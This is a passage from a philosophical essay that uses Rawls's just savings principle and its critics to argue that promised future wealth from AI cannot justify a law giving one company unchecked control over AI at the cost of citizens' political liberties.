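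He has the same complaint about Dasgupta's preferred remedy, which is to adjust the curvature of utility. Dasgupta would set *d* close to zero and *n* between 2 and 3, or perhaps higher. The saving rate falls to 50% if *n* is 2 and to 33% if *n* is 3. He tests these values by comparing a person who consumes $360 a year with one who consumes $36,000. If *n* is 2, a 1% loss for the poor person is as bad as a 50% loss for the rich one. If *n* is 3, it is as bad as a 93% loss. As *n* rises without limit, net saving falls to zero. Dasgupta notes that the economist Robert Solow treated this extreme as one interpretation of Rawls. But it amounts to applying the difference principle across generations, which Rawls refuses to do because it would keep poor societies poor.

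Arrow has a better reason than his choice of 1% for resisting the two-thirds rate. He holds that a person is an end and not merely a means to the welfare of others, so each generation may give its own welfare some extra weight. Dasgupta replies that such partiality belongs in private life, and that public officials should not act on it when they decide for everyone. This reply has less force against Rawls's limit. The limit protects the living from unlimited demands, as Arrow wants, but it gives every other generation the same protection and doesn't count anyone's welfare for less because of when they live.

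### What this means for the wealth argument

Rawls never discussed AI, but his principle applies fairly directly to the wealth argument. Suppose that just institutions need an output of 1,000 units, and that people a century from now will have 1,500 without the fifty-year law and 4,000 with it. They would have enough either way. The living therefore have no duty of justice to provide the extra 2,500 units, or any larger surplus, and so no duty to give up anything for it, least of all their say over AI.

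A defender could appeal to the difference principle and argue that a society that must do the best it can for the least advantaged may also have to grow as fast as it can. Rawls denied this in *Justice as Fairness*, his later restatement of the theory. Picchio illustrates this with three policies that give the worst-off and best-off groups 3 and 3, 4 and 6, or 5 and 12. If the last is possible only at very high levels of production, a just society may decline it, for instance because its members would rather work less. The difference principle governs which inequalities are acceptable at whatever level of wealth people choose. Picchio thinks the choosers would prefer a savings principle that requires continual growth, but he presents it as a rival to Rawls's.

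Citizens may still want to leave their descendants more than justice requires. Rawls says that saving for other purposes is "another matter", and a country could vote to invest heavily in AI research in the hope of curing diseases, but that would be a gift. The wealth argument can give people a reason to be generous, but a government cannot use it to claim that those who refuse are failing in a duty to their descendants.

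The case would be different if later people would have fewer than 1,000 units without the law. A defender therefore does better to argue about where the threshold lies and to claim that present societies have not yet reached it.

### Whether rich societies have saved enough

For Rawls, the accumulation phase ends only once just institutions are firmly established and *all* the basic liberties are effective. Few people would say their own country meets this test. Where private donors dominate elections, for example, poorer citizens do not have the fair value of their political liberties. A defender of the wealth argument could conclude that even rich societies are still in the accumulation phase, and that growth from AI is part of what they owe.

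This would revive the duty to save, but only up to a limit. Even in the accumulation phase, a generation owes only the scheduled rate of saving, not everything that would speed up progress, and it can leave part of the work to its successors. The defender would also have to show that the liberties are ineffective because capital is lacking. For example, prisoners in one country might wait three years for a trial because there are too few judges, while in another the ruling party picks the judges and tells them how to decide. A richer economy could pay for more judges in the first country, but in the second it would just give the ruling party more money.

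Rich democracies have some problems of the first kind, such as underfunded legal aid. But Rawls suggests remedying unequal political influence through public funding of parties and wider ownership of property, and neither requires the economy to grow tenfold first. If legislators refuse to adopt these remedies, the obstacle is political. This is consistent with Rawls's remark that a just society need not be very rich.

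Rawls's broad definition of capital gives the defender a better argument. New technology may change what just institutions need. A court can't review a decision made with the help of AI if nobody outside the company understands the system, so later generations may need independent inspectors, public computers for testing, and judges with technical training. On this view, the threshold isn't permanently fixed, and a society that had reached the steady state could have to start accumulating again.

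In that case, the living would owe the next generation the capacity to check AI, and a law that puts a company beyond the reach of courts does nothing to build that capacity.

### Poor societies and the duty of assistance

Many countries are much further from the threshold, and a defender can point to them instead. Rawls discusses these countries in *The Law of Peoples*, his book on relations between societies. He calls a society burdened if its history and circumstances make just or decent institutions very hard to achieve. It may lack skills, technology and money, or a political culture that can protect human rights. Rawls holds that better-off societies have a duty to assist it.

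Like the duty to save, this duty of assistance ends once it meets its target. Mises Review, published by the libertarian Mises Institute, quotes Rawls as saying that assistance can end even though the society "may still be relatively poor". It also recounts his example of two countries that start equally wealthy. One invests in industry, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Since both have decent institutions and made their own choices, Rawls thinks the first owes the second nothing for the difference.

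The two duties may have a common source. *A Rawlsian Dual Duty Of Assistance* interprets the duty of assistance as a specific form of the natural duty of justice, which Rawls also uses to explain saving. It adds a requirement that Rawls overlooked, to help maintain foreign institutions that are already well ordered.

Some think the duty is demanding. *Duties to Burdened Societies*, a thesis from Durham University, argues that even within Rawls's framework it is more demanding than its supporters assume. The thesis also examines when a country stops being burdened. With a higher cut-off, more countries would count as burdened and richer ones would owe more help. *Rawls' Duty of Assistance* also finds the duty demanding, because helping every burdened society become well ordered means helping to reshape its political institutions, which is more than most advocates of global redistribution ask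 of rich countries.

Global poverty gives the wealth argument little support, though it is a better reason for sacrifice than enriching people who will have enough anyway. People in burdened societies need help now, and faster growth in the country that controls AI would not help them unless that country shared the proceeds. If their main problem is a government that ignores the law, money may not solve it and could even help that government stay in power.

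AI might more directly supply some of what burdened societies lack, since Rawls counts knowledge and skills as capital. A system that helped to train nurses or keep reliable land records could bring a society closer to the threshold at little cost, because software is cheap to copy. But then the duty would be to give people access to the system. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single AGI project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely than several projects would, so anyone who defends sole control by appealing to the world's poor would have to explain why it is the way to reach them.

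## Whether the limit on saving survives its critics

Rawls's limit lets citizens answer the wealth argument without disputing any forecast about AI. A defender of the fifty-year law therefore has good reason to attack the limit, and philosophers have criticized it since the 1970s. Some doubt that people in the original position would agree to save at all. Others think they would save, but wouldn't stop where Rawls says they would.

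### Why contemporaries would save nothing

The self-interested choosers in the original position don't know which generation they belong to, but Rawls lets them know that they all belong to the same one. Suppose they can either save a fixed amount or save nothing. The table shows, in made-up units, what each chooser would have left to live on.

| | Earlier generations saved | Earlier generations did not save |
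|---|---|---|
| Save | 13 | 8 |
| Save nothing | 15 | 10 |

The choosers can't change what earlier generations did, and saving leaves them 2 units worse off either way, so self-interested choosers save nothing. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if no one does. If every generation reasons this way, each ends up with 10 units, when nearly all could have had 13.

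The veil of ignorance normally prevents selfish choices, but it fails here because everyone at the meeting gains from the same selfish choice and the people who lose are absent.

Rawls thought that the obvious remedy, including every generation in the original position, would "stretch fantasy too far". Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) point out in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that political institutions affect how many people are born and who they are, so an assembly of everyone who will ever live could choose a principle under which some of its own members would never exist. Admitting merely possible people would give a say to some who will never live under the principles. It would also require them to compare existing with never existing, and it is far from clear that this comparison makes sense.

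### Heads of families

In 1971 Rawls solved the problem by describing the choosers as heads of family lines who care about their nearest descendants and would therefore save for them.

The philosopher Jane English objected that Rawls had not justified saving. As Picchio reports, she complained that it was "being built into the premises of the theory". Rawls had set out to show what self-interested people would agree to under fair conditions, and when they wouldn't agree to save, he gave them a new motive that produced the answer he wanted. He later called this solution defective.

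The objection matters for AI because the amount of saving would depend on how much the theorist assumes the choosers care about their descendants. Choosers who care moderately about their children might pay for schools, while choosers who would do anything for their great-grandchildren might accept the fifty-year law. The fairness of the original position gives no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

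Brandstedt adds that a society that neglects its descendants may be cold or baffling without being unfair. He also points out that most people care a great deal about their children and yet have allowed the climate to change, so the neglect probably doesn't come from a lack of affection.

His own remedy is to add what he calls the sustainability of values to the list of goods that everyone has reason to want. He borrows from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what people do, such as cancer research and religious traditions, would lose its point if they knew that nobody would live after them. Choosers who don't know their own projects would therefore want society to continue, which gives them a self-interested reason to save. This reason also supports a limit on saving. A medical researcher needs successors who can carry on her work, but they don't need to be four times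 as rich as she is to do it.

In *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, Paden relies instead on the choosers' sense of justice. He would treat future people as outsiders whom the living must help to join a just society. His aim, too, is membership in that society rather than the greatest possible wealth.

### The principle one would want one's predecessors to have followed

In his later work Rawls dropped the assumption of family affection and instead required the choosers to pick a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Someone who hopes to inherit roads, courts and universities can't choose to save nothing. Rawls credited this idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and acknowledged that English had reached it independently.

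The new condition may be as ad hoc as the old motive. Rawls's other conditions on the choice are general, such as the rule that principles must not name particular people. Brandstedt notes that this one seems to serve only to solve the savings problem. The philosopher Daniel Attas defends it by appealing to one of the general conditions, which excludes any principle that is reasonable to follow only when others follow a different one. Mogensen replies that this doesn't exclude saving nothing. According to the argument from the table, a self-interested generation does better by not saving, even if the others don't save either.

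Mogensen also finds it unclear what "want" means here. If it refers to the rate at which the choosers would most like their predecessors to have saved, that rate may be very high, since most people would enjoy inheriting a fortune. The living would then have to save at that rate too, which is close to what the wealth argument needs.

A further difficulty is that the first generation has no predecessors, so it saves for others and receives nothing in return. Attas regards the idea of a first generation as closer to mythology than to philosophy. Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that there could still have been a first generation to whom justice applied, even if nobody can say exactly which of our ancestors belonged to it. Picchio assumes even less, defining the first generation as the one that starts a fair system of cooperation and begins to save. Any generation that has to make a new kind of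 sacrifice is in a similar position, because no earlier generation made that sacrifice for it.

The condition also faces the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose the fifty-year law passes. People take different jobs, move to different cities, and have children at different times or with different partners. After enough generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the law. A policy can therefore leave later people badly off without making any of them worse off, since without it they would never have been born.

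This has an absurd result for Rawls's condition. Choosers who are glad to be alive would want earlier generations to have saved in whatever way led to their own birth. A woman whose grandparents met while doing forced labour on a dam would have to want the forced labour to have happened. Any pattern of saving would count as just merely because it happened. Rawls can't tell the choosers to assume they would have been born anyway, because he insists they should not reason from false premises.

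The non-identity problem also complicates the wealth argument. If the law changes who is born, it does not make the rich people of the next century better off, because without it they would not have existed. A defender can still say that a world of rich people is better than a world of poorer ones, but that judgement does not describe a benefit that the living owe to anyone in particular.

Johan Gustafsson devised a case that makes the problem worse. Suppose the first generation can either save for a second generation, which will live much better, or consume everything and leave no descendants. Behind the veil, its members reason that their choice determines whether anyone else ever lives, but not whether they themselves exist, since they are already here choosing. They conclude that they must be the first generation and will do best by consuming everything. Their choice trivially passes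 Rawls's later test, because there were no earlier generations from whom they could have wanted anything.

Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the reply that the veil should hide any option that reveals the choosers' generation. They argue that the veil exists to stop people from favouring themselves over others, and if the first generation leaves no descendants, there are no others. The choosers then learn only something true of everyone who will ever live.

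### Treating a choice as evidence

Mogensen's answer to all these problems starts from a dispute about rational choice. According to causal decision theory, a person should choose the act she expects to cause the best results. According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the act she would be happiest to learn she was going to choose.

The two theories give different advice in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers a player a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the player does now can change their contents. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find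 $1 million in it.

Mogensen thinks the choosers in the original position should treat their decision about saving as evidence of what earlier generations did. Rawls tells them to assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose, and Mogensen applies this to past generations too. In the earlier table, a chooser who decides to save learns that her predecessors saved, and expects to have 13. If she decides to save nothing, she learns that they also saved nothing, and expects 10. She can't expect 15, which she would get only if her predecessors had followed a different principle from hers. So she saves, although she cares only about herself and knows she can't affect the past.

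English had similarly argued that choosers should assume that other generations save justly. Brandstedt objects that Rawls had assumed full compliance from the start, and the savings problem arose anyway. On Mogensen's account, both could be right, because compliance by earlier generations gives a chooser a reason to save only if she counts good news about the past as a reason to act.

The non-identity problem also disappears. The choosers already know that they exist, so no choice they make can be evidence about whether they were born. They have no reason to favour the particular history that produced them.

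Invented numbers can illustrate Gustafsson's case. Suppose the first generation has 10 units if it consumes everything. If it saves, it has 8 and a second generation has 20. On the causal view, the choosers work out that they are the first generation and take the 10. On the evidential view, they can't tell which generation they are before they choose, because their choice doesn't cause a second generation to exist and they only learn from it whether there is one. If they choose to consume everything, they learn that they are the first generation and have 10. If they choose to save, they learn that there are two generations and that they may belong to either. With an equal chance of each, they can expect 14 on average.

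Mogensen argues that Rawls's theory already needed choosers to treat their own choices as evidence of what others choose, so this assumption wasn't added just to get the answer Rawls wanted. Each chooser ignores the risk of disagreement because the others are in exactly her position and will choose as she does. But she doesn't cause their choices, so she can safely ignore that risk only if she treats her own choice as evidence of theirs. Rawls's principles also govern the social positions into which people are born, and a chooser likewise can't cause the position she was born into.

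This is a good defence, though it won't persuade someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It explains why the choosers would save something, but not how much.

### How far the choosers would go

The rate depends on how the choosers deal with uncertainty. In the earlier table, a chooser who saves has 13 if she had predecessors, but only 8 if she belongs to the first generation. If *q* is her chance of belonging to the first generation, she can expect 8*q* + 13(1 − *q*), which is more than 10 if *q* is below 60%. But if she follows maximin, the rule of making the worst possible outcome as good as possible, she compares 8 with 10 and saves nothing. Rawls therefore rejects maximin for saving, but Gustafsson and Mogensen note that he suggests nothing to replace it.

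They use expected well-being instead, and then have to decide how to count generations that may never exist. In one of their cases, the choosers have 5 if they don't save. If they save, the first generation has 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation will exist and have 13. The value of saving can come out in three ways:

- 7, if a chooser thinks herself equally likely to belong to either generation, whether or not the second is certain to exist: (1 + 13)/2.
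- 5, if she treats the three possible positions as equally likely, namely the first generation with a successor, the second generation, and the first generation alone: (1 + 13 + 1)/3.
- 4, if she takes the average within each outcome and then allows for the even chance of each: (7 + 1)/2.

Gustafsson and Mogensen defend the calculation that gives 4. With either of the other calculations, people who face a series of choices can follow a plan that, whatever happens, leaves everyone worse off than another available plan would. The calculation they defend leads to a form of average utilitarianism, which tells a society to maximize the expected average well-being of everyone who ever lives.

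A principle of this kind revives the wealth argument, because it sets no point at which saving may stop. Imagine 100 generations of equal size, where the first has 10 units and the rest have 20 each. If the first gives up 9 of its units and each later generation gains 1, the average rises from 19.9 to 20.8. The principle would therefore require the poorest generation to make this sacrifice for people who would have been twice as rich without it.

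Average utilitarianism has other unattractive consequences. For example, whether it is good to have a child today could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that self-interested choosers would not care about such objections, but they concede that these may count against the whole method of choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance.

A Rawlsian can also object to using expected well-being. Rawls doubted that the choosers could assign probabilities to their positions, and in this example the case for saving depends entirely on which way of assigning them is right. Mogensen shows that cautious choosers without precise probabilities can also use his evidential reading, so it doesn't commit anyone to the average principle. But Rawls never showed that cautious choosers would arrive at exactly his limit on saving.

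### Picchio's case for continual growth

Picchio agrees with Rawls that the choosers can't assign probabilities, because they don't know how many generations there will be. He proposes that they follow maximax, the rule of making the *best* possible outcome as good as possible. He thinks this is reasonable if they stand to gain a lot and can't end up with anything unacceptable. He illustrates the rule's results with figures for income and wealth.

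| Savings principle | First generation | Second | Third | Later | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Continual growth | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Saving only for the last generation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | highest of all |

Choosers who hope to be born late prefer Rawls's principle to no saving, and prefer continual growth to Rawls's principle. But they should then like the bottom row best, in which almost everyone stays poor so that the last generation can be extremely rich. Picchio rules this out by arguing that the choosers can't imagine being the last generation, because society is a system of cooperation that passes from each generation to the next. This seems strained, because not knowing when the generations will end is different from knowing that they won't. Choosers who can imagine being the first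 generation can presumably also imagine being the last.

His table also weighs every gain in wealth equally, so a rise from 4 to 5 counts the same as a rise from 5 to 6, even though he sets 5 as the level at which just institutions are secure. For Rawls, saving up to 5 makes people's liberties effective, and saving beyond it only makes them richer. Choosers who care more about their liberties than about extra income would therefore have a special reason to want their predecessors to reach 5. This explains why 5 is not an arbitrary place to stop, though it doesn't prove that the duty to save ends there, since the choosers might still welcome more.

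Picchio's argument from fairness seems stronger. Each generation can repay its predecessors only by giving to its successors. Under Rawls's principle, people born after the accumulation phase benefit from everyone's saving and need only maintain what they inherit, which Picchio considers a kind of free riding. A Rawlsian can answer that these people do pass on what they received, and that they cheat no one by not adding to it.

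If Picchio is right, part of the wealth argument survives, because even a rich and just society has a duty to leave its successors richer. But he wants saving rates low enough not to burden anyone, and he allows a very advanced society to leave the next generation only marginally better off. In the earlier example, output would reach 1,500 units within a century even without the fifty-year law. A society that starts with the 1,000 units just institutions need and grows steadily to 1,500 already does what Picchio requires.

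### Three other accounts of saving

Steven Wall challenges the foundations of Rawls's theory in *Just savings and the difference principle* (2003), arguing that the savings principle and the difference principle are in tension. He thinks the savings principle rests on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike the difference principle, this view allows a large enough gain for richer people to outweigh a loss for poorer ones. Suppose a unit of income counts half as much for someone four times as rich. On this view, a poor generation should then give up 1 unit whenever this brings a later generation that rich more than 2 units.

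Wall's view supports the wealth argument more than Picchio's does, because it allows a larger promised gain to justify a larger sacrifice. But Wall also concludes that the reasons behind just saving count against the difference principle and favour a less egalitarian rule. Anyone who defends the argument with Wall's view would have to accept that a large gain for today's rich can also justify a loss for today's poor. Picchio replies that the difference principle rests on reciprocity between people who cooperate rather than priority for the worse off, so Rawls could have separate reasons for his two principles.

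Attas reaches a more moderate conclusion in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*. According to Picchio, he accepts Rawls's two phases and holds that a society may keep saving after it has secured just institutions, provided that this benefits the least advantaged group. This would allow a country to invest heavily in AI but wouldn't oblige it to. A defender of the fifty-year law would also have to show that the gains reach the worst off, which a forecast of average wealth can't show.

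Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, reverse the wealth argument. They base the duty to save during the accumulation phase on equal liberty and apply the difference principle afterward. Once accumulation ends, they argue, it is in principle unfair to pass on either more or less than one inherited. For example, if a generation inherits 1,000 units and leaves 1,100, it could have spent the extra 100 on its own poorest members, who may be worse off than anyone in the next generation.

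On this view, even a voluntary gift to the future can be unjust. If a comfortable majority votes to invest in AI by cutting income support, the poor pay for the majority's gift. Gaspart and Gosseries allow exceptions, since growth is sometimes compatible with doing the best for the worst off. A new vaccine might help today's poor and make later generations richer.

Vrousalis (2014), in *Gosseries on Intergenerational Savings*, doubts that Gosseries interprets Rawls correctly and finds his position implausible in its own right. In *Are inequalities between us and the dead intergenerationally unjust?* (2019), Gosseries stresses that an unjust inequality between generations need not mean that either wronged the other, so inheriting more than one's ancestors had does not in itself make anyone guilty. The case for limiting saving still matters for defenders of the wealth argument, because poor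 people alive today may need the money more than anyone will a century from now.

### A duty to grow is not a duty to obey

Even if the critics are right that the living have a duty to make later generations richer, that duty would determine only roughly how much to invest, not who should control what they invest in. A government could raise 5% of national income for AI research and give it to one company that no court can overrule, or to several laboratories under ordinary law. People today would give up the same amount of consumption either way, but only the first option would also take away their say in how AI is controlled.

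A defender of concentrated AI control therefore needs to show that a society with more checks couldn't fulfill the duty. This is very hard on Picchio's principle, because modest growth is enough. If several regulated companies can keep the economy growing by 2% a year, a single company that would achieve 3% has no claim to power based on that duty.

The extra growth does count on Wall's view or on average utilitarianism. Defenders of concentrated control then have to show that one controller would produce it, which Hadshar and Davidson give reasons to doubt. The losses also count, including what people suffer if the controller becomes corrupt or incompetent and nobody can remove it.

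An average utilitarian would have to support the fifty-year law if the expected gains still exceeded all these losses, because she values a say over AI only for its effect on well-being. Picchio, like Rawls, ranks saving below the basic liberties, so a society that accepted Picchio's duty of continual growth would still have to pursue growth without making those liberties unequal.

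## Whether equal political power can be given up as a form of saving

A generation usually saves by consuming less. Under the fifty-year law, citizens would instead give up their say over AI so that their descendants can be richer. This might count as an unusual kind of saving if political power could be set aside for the next generation like other goods, but Rawls's ranking of his principles rules out giving it up in exchange for wealth. He allows some exchanges of one liberty for another, however, and a defender of concentrated AI control can try to appeal to those.

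### What ranks above saving

In Rawls's final statement, the principles of justice come in this order:

1. Equal basic liberties, which include the fair value of the political liberties.
2. Fair equality of opportunity, under which people with similar talents and motivation have similar chances of reaching any position, whatever their class.
3. The difference principle, which applies to what remains after society has done its required saving.

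Saving therefore limits only the difference principle, the lowest-ranked of Rawls's principles. A finance minister who sets money aside for a technical college has less to spend on income support. She can't also take votes away from the people who receive that support to fund the college, because the difference principle does not distribute votes. Under the first of Rawls's two priority rules, a society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty.

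In *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, Taylor lists aims that cannot justify sacrificing the basic liberties under this rule, including efficiency, utilitarian ideals and perfectionist ideals (those that direct society towards human excellence in art, science or culture). A promise that sole control of AI would give later generations a golden age of science therefore cannot justify the sacrifice any more than a promise of wealth can.

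Rawls defends the ranking partly on the ground that people in the original position want to be free to revise their aims and to have some control over the laws that shape those aims. He also appeals to self-respect. Everyone can have the status of an equal citizen at once, whereas one person can gain status based on income only if another loses it. Someone who accepts a lesser vote publicly accepts a lower rank and has less power to defend whatever she got in exchange.

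The ranking can still look extreme. Suppose a tiny but permanent reduction in ordinary citizens' influence would bring a cure for dementia thirty years sooner. Many people would accept that exchange, and it isn't obviously irrational. Rawls admits that the ranking seems extreme at first sight and surely fails in some circumstances. He also applies it only once a society can make its liberties effective, since people may need a certain level of material security first. This condition matters more to very poor societies than to rich democracies. Anyone who uses the cure to defend concentrating control of AI also has to show that finding it requires the loss of influence, since a laboratory that courts can overrule could look for the same cure.

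### Keynes on saving by the rich

In section 46 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls answers an objection that closely resembles the wealth argument. He writes that some people may hold that large enough later benefits justify present inequalities "in wealth and authority". These inequalities violate only his second principle, so they concern incomes and positions rather than basic liberties. The fifty-year law goes further because it also reduces political liberty.

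Rawls's main example comes from *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, in which the economist John Maynard Keynes described how European society before the First World War put much of its growing income in the hands of the people least likely to spend it. The new rich preferred the power that investment gave them to the pleasures of consumption, and this inequality made vast accumulations of capital possible. Meanwhile, most people saw "some continuous improvement" in daily life.

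Rawls thinks Keynes presumably means that the workers would have been even worse off under any arrangement that was really possible. On that reading, the inequality helped the people who suffered from it, and its defence didn't depend on what later generations gained, although Keynes can sound as if he is defending keeping workers poor for their grandchildren's sake. Rawls says only what a defender of the claim would have to prove, and doesn't judge whether it was true.

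Keynes's phrase about continuous improvement only partly supports this reading, because it compares workers with their own past, while Rawls's test compares them with what they would have had under another system. A worker's wages could rise every year and still be half of what a different system would have paid him. Defending concentrated AI control on the grounds that everyone will be richer than today has the same problem, since people might also be richer than today without it.

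Keynes himself doubted that the system could last. He thought it depended on unstable psychological conditions, because it was not natural for a population with so few comforts to save so much. Rawls adds that a society should enrich a few people to raise investment funds only in special circumstances, which include frugality among the rich. Even this old justification would not cover a company that spent its AI profits on palaces or political campaigns.

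Rawls's second priority rule covers such cases. It allows an excessive rate of saving, meaning one higher than the just savings principle requires, only if the extra saving lightens the overall load on the people who have to do it. Suppose the principle requires a government to save 8% of output, but the government saves 15% for five years to build sea walls. The extra saving is acceptable if the same people would otherwise lose even more to floods, but not if its only effect is to provide cheaper land for people who settle there a century later.

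### A comparison in numbers

This example uses invented figures to apply the rule to AI. Suppose the least advantaged people alive today have 10 units of income and wealth after doing all the saving that justice requires. In every row, later people have enough to support just institutions.

| | Least advantaged now | Least advantaged in a century | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checks on AI | 10 | 60 | 70 |
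| Concentrated AI control | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Concentrated AI control with compensation | 11 | 100 | 111 |

Someone who wants the largest sum prefers 8 and 100 to 10 and 60. Under Rawls's rule this choice is unjust, because the people who bear the burden lose 2 units and get nothing back. It would still be unjust if the later figure were 1,000 instead of 100.

That seems rigid, and Rawls faces a similar complaint about the difference principle, that it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the rich to depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replies that real societies don't face such choices, because open competition and a growing supply of educated people tend to narrow large gaps. This reply may work less well for AI. If one company owned the systems that did most of the work, educated workers could not compete away its advantage.

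But a government that expects enormous later gains can usually share them with the living. It can invest less in other things, perhaps by postponing a railway, and spend the money on income support. Later people would have slightly less than 100, and today's poorest could have more than 10. A defender who insists on 8 for today's poorest has to explain why the people giving something up for such a large gain can't receive even a small part of it.

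A well-off majority might want to choose 8 and 100 anyway, as a gift to the future. For public spending beyond what justice requires, Rawls proposes that citizens must agree unanimously, or nearly so, on both the project and how to share its cost, because the state should not force some people to pay for benefits that only others want. If that rule applies to extra investment in AI, the poorest could refuse to go from 10 to 8.

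Compensation removes the economic objection, at least if no other arrangement would give the least advantaged more than 11, but the political objection remains. The units measure income and wealth, so the table doesn't show who can overrule the company. If the law makes political liberty unequal, it violates a higher-ranked principle, even if the least advantaged would receive 22.

People who trade their political power for income could also lose the income. In Noema, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning discuss proposals for AI companies to promise the public a portion of their profits if they capture too large a share of the economy. They warn that by the time the payments are due, the companies may be powerful enough to avoid paying and citizens too weak to make them pay.

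### The long-term prospects of the least favoured

A defender can quote Rawls to support choosing 8 and 100. When he explains how high the social minimum should be, he says the difference principle concerns "the long-term prospects of the least favored extending over future generations". Read alone, the phrase seems to mean that the poor of every generation form one group, whose prospects look better with 8 and 100 than with 10 and 60.

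The rest of the passage supports the opposite reading. Rawls is explaining why the difference principle doesn't require a very high minimum. He then says that a savings principle must first determine how much society invests, and soon afterwards that the difference principle does not hold between generations. The phrase gives a reason to save something, but the savings principle limits how much.

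The figures don't support the defender's case either. Under a rule that protects the lowest position in either generation, 10 is better than 8. To prefer 8 and 100, the defender has to add or average the figures, which amounts to utilitarian reasoning about the poor.

The Keynes passage is slightly more open to interpretation. Rawls refers there to "the laboring man", which could mean a typical worker of any period, and elsewhere he describes the least advantaged as a group that extends over time. A defender might therefore count what workers gained in 1910 as a benefit to the same group that suffered in 1870. But Rawls explicitly denies that Keynes justifies the hardships of the poor by the greater welfare of later generations. He also allows the normal limits on saving to be exceeded only if respecting them would have caused even greater injury to "those on whom the injustice falls", and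 those people include workers who died in 1890 and gained nothing from the wages of 1910.

### Burke and Hegel on a governing class

Section 46 also discusses unequal authority. Rawls cites the eighteenth-century British statesman Edmund Burke, who believed that the wise rule of the great families contributed to the general welfare from generation to generation. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel defended restrictions such as primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits the estate. He thought they produced a landed class fit to rule because it depended on neither the state nor the pursuit of profit. According to this tradition, without a secure governing class the stakes of politics become too high, and people without culture or conviction fight to control the state for their narrow ends.

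Some supporters of a single AI project argue similarly that a secure group should be in charge, free from the pressure that makes rivals careless.

Rawls doesn't decide whether Burke and Hegel were right about their societies, but he says defenders of a closed governing class must show that removing the restrictions would leave disadvantaged people with even fewer opportunities. Showing that everyone, including the poorest, benefits from the closed class isn't enough. He says such claims may look self-serving and hypocritical but have the right form. *Rawls, Just Savings and Priority Principles* (2011), a blog commentary on these sections, rightly calls the requirement a very strong condition.

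Suppose a law reserves all advanced AI research for one company, so an engineer elsewhere can no longer start her own company to do it. A higher income would not justify her loss of opportunity. A defender of the law has to show that it gives her better career options than she would have without it, perhaps because an unregulated race would wreck the economy. Rawls lets the defender consider the long run, so a ban that took away some of her chances this year but gave her better ones within ten years might be justified. On the most natural reading, better careers for people born a century from now would not be enough, because the restriction must help those with the lesser opportunity.

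### Votes, influence and authority at work

Concentrated AI control can reduce people's power through the law, private influence on politics, or a company's hierarchy. Rawls's principles treat these losses differently.

| What people lose | Principle that applies | What could justify the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The vote, or checks by courts and parliaments | Equal basic liberties | Better protection of liberty, never wealth |
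| A fair chance to influence politics, because a company has too much power | Fair value of the political liberties, also part of the first principle | Better protection of liberty, never wealth; society should normally counteract the loss |
| Authority over decisions inside a company | Fair opportunity and the difference principle | Fair competition for the top posts, and benefits for the least advantaged |

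**Votes and constitutional checks.** Rawls distinguishes between a less extensive liberty and an unequal one. A bill of rights prevents majorities from passing certain laws, so everyone's vote can achieve less, but the limit is the same for all. Such a limit is just if it makes people's liberties as a whole more secure. A country could use this reasoning to justify an AI safety board that a simple majority couldn't overrule for ten years, as long as the limits applied equally to everyone and courts could review the board's decisions.

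The fifty-year law is different because it gives the people who run one company a power that no other citizens have. Rawls allows unequal liberty only if those who have less of it could accept the arrangement in return for greater protection of their other liberties. But the law also removes the courts that would normally protect them. Rawls's account of the rule of law requires that no one judge their own case. If the company's AI wrongly identified a man as a criminal and police arrested him, no court could overrule the company.

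Rawls allows that unequal votes might be just in some cases. John Stuart Mill proposed plural voting, which would give extra votes to people with more education. Rawls compares this to passengers who let a captain steer because he knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. If government were like that, Rawls says, plural voting might be perfectly just. His 1982 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* gives primacy to the basic liberties as a family and counts self-government as only one important value among others. A defender of concentrated control could therefore argue that ordinary people's freedoms would be safer if AI experts had more say.

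The comparison with a ship's captain shows how much such a defender has to prove. A captain usually shares the danger if his ship sinks, and a court can try him for negligence, while a company can profit from decisions that harm its users. Even Mill wanted educated voters to have only enough extra influence to block unfair laws, not enough to pass such laws in their own favour, and the fifty-year law has no comparable limit.

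Rawls also thinks self-government benefits citizens in ways beyond protecting their other freedoms. Citizens who have to form political opinions and justify them to others develop their abilities and learn to consider interests besides their own. They are more likely to see one another as partners than as obstacles. Expert rulers could deprive citizens of these benefits even while keeping everyone safe.

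**Private influence on politics.** A company can also gain political power while everyone keeps an equal vote. Wealth for later generations can't excuse this loss of equal political power either. But while a legislature must repeal a law that unjustly takes away people's votes, it may be able to tolerate a company's lead in AI if it counteracts the resulting political influence. For example, it could fund parties publicly or restrict how the company uses its systems in elections.

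These measures might not be enough. Huang and Manning point out in Noema that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work and taxes. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, citizens would mainly receive money from the state rather than supply it. A government that could fund itself by taxing one AI company might listen more to the company than to voters, even if every party had the same campaign budget. The legislature would have to reduce the company's power directly to restore fair value.

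Rawls applies his second principle to organisations, including companies, that use differences in authority and responsibility. A chief executive may decide which model the engineers train next without giving them a vote, if people can compete fairly for the top job and the hierarchy benefits the least advantaged. Economic gains can help justify this kind of inequality, though not unequal voting rights. But a promise to enrich later generations can't justify more sacrifice than the savings principle allows.

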